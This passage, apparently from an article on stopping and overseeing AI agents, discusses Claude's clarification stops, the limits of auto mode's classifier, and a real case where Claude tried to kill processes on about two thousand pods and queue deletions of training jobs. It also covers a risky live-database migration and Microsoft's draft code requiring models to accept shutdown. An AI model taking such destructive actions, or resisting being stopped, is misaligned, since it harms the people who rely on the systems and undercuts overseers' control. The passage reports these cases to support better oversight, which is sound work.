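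Claude also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight. But auto mode, which became the default for most individual users in August 2026, encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions. The classifier returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. However, it reacts to dangerous actions, so it won't catch an agent that has misunderstood the task but is doing nothing dangerous.

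### Stopping halfway

A person has no time to interrupt a fast action. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to end processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which cloud software runs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs in progress. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, and someone watching the screen could hardly have stopped them partway through.

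With slower actions, stopping can do damage. Anthropic's log of agent mistakes includes an attempt to run migrations, which change how a database organises its records, on a live database. Stopping a migration halfway could leave some records in the old form and some in the new, so it might be safer to finish or reverse it. Whoever takes over has to know which steps have already run, and finding out takes longer if the agent's log is hard to follow. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study said it was hard to go back "if I don't check it immediately".

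Stopping an agent also depends on its model accepting being stopped. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. Such rules are useful, but they don't provide a way to stop a model that breaks them.

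Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for that kind of control in October. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports his view that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. A company that suspects an employee cancels their password rather than asking them to stop using it. Similarly, a stop button should cut off the agent's access to browsers, files and accounts, whatever the agent is doing. For the half-finished migration, users also need a gentler control that pauses the agent after its current step.
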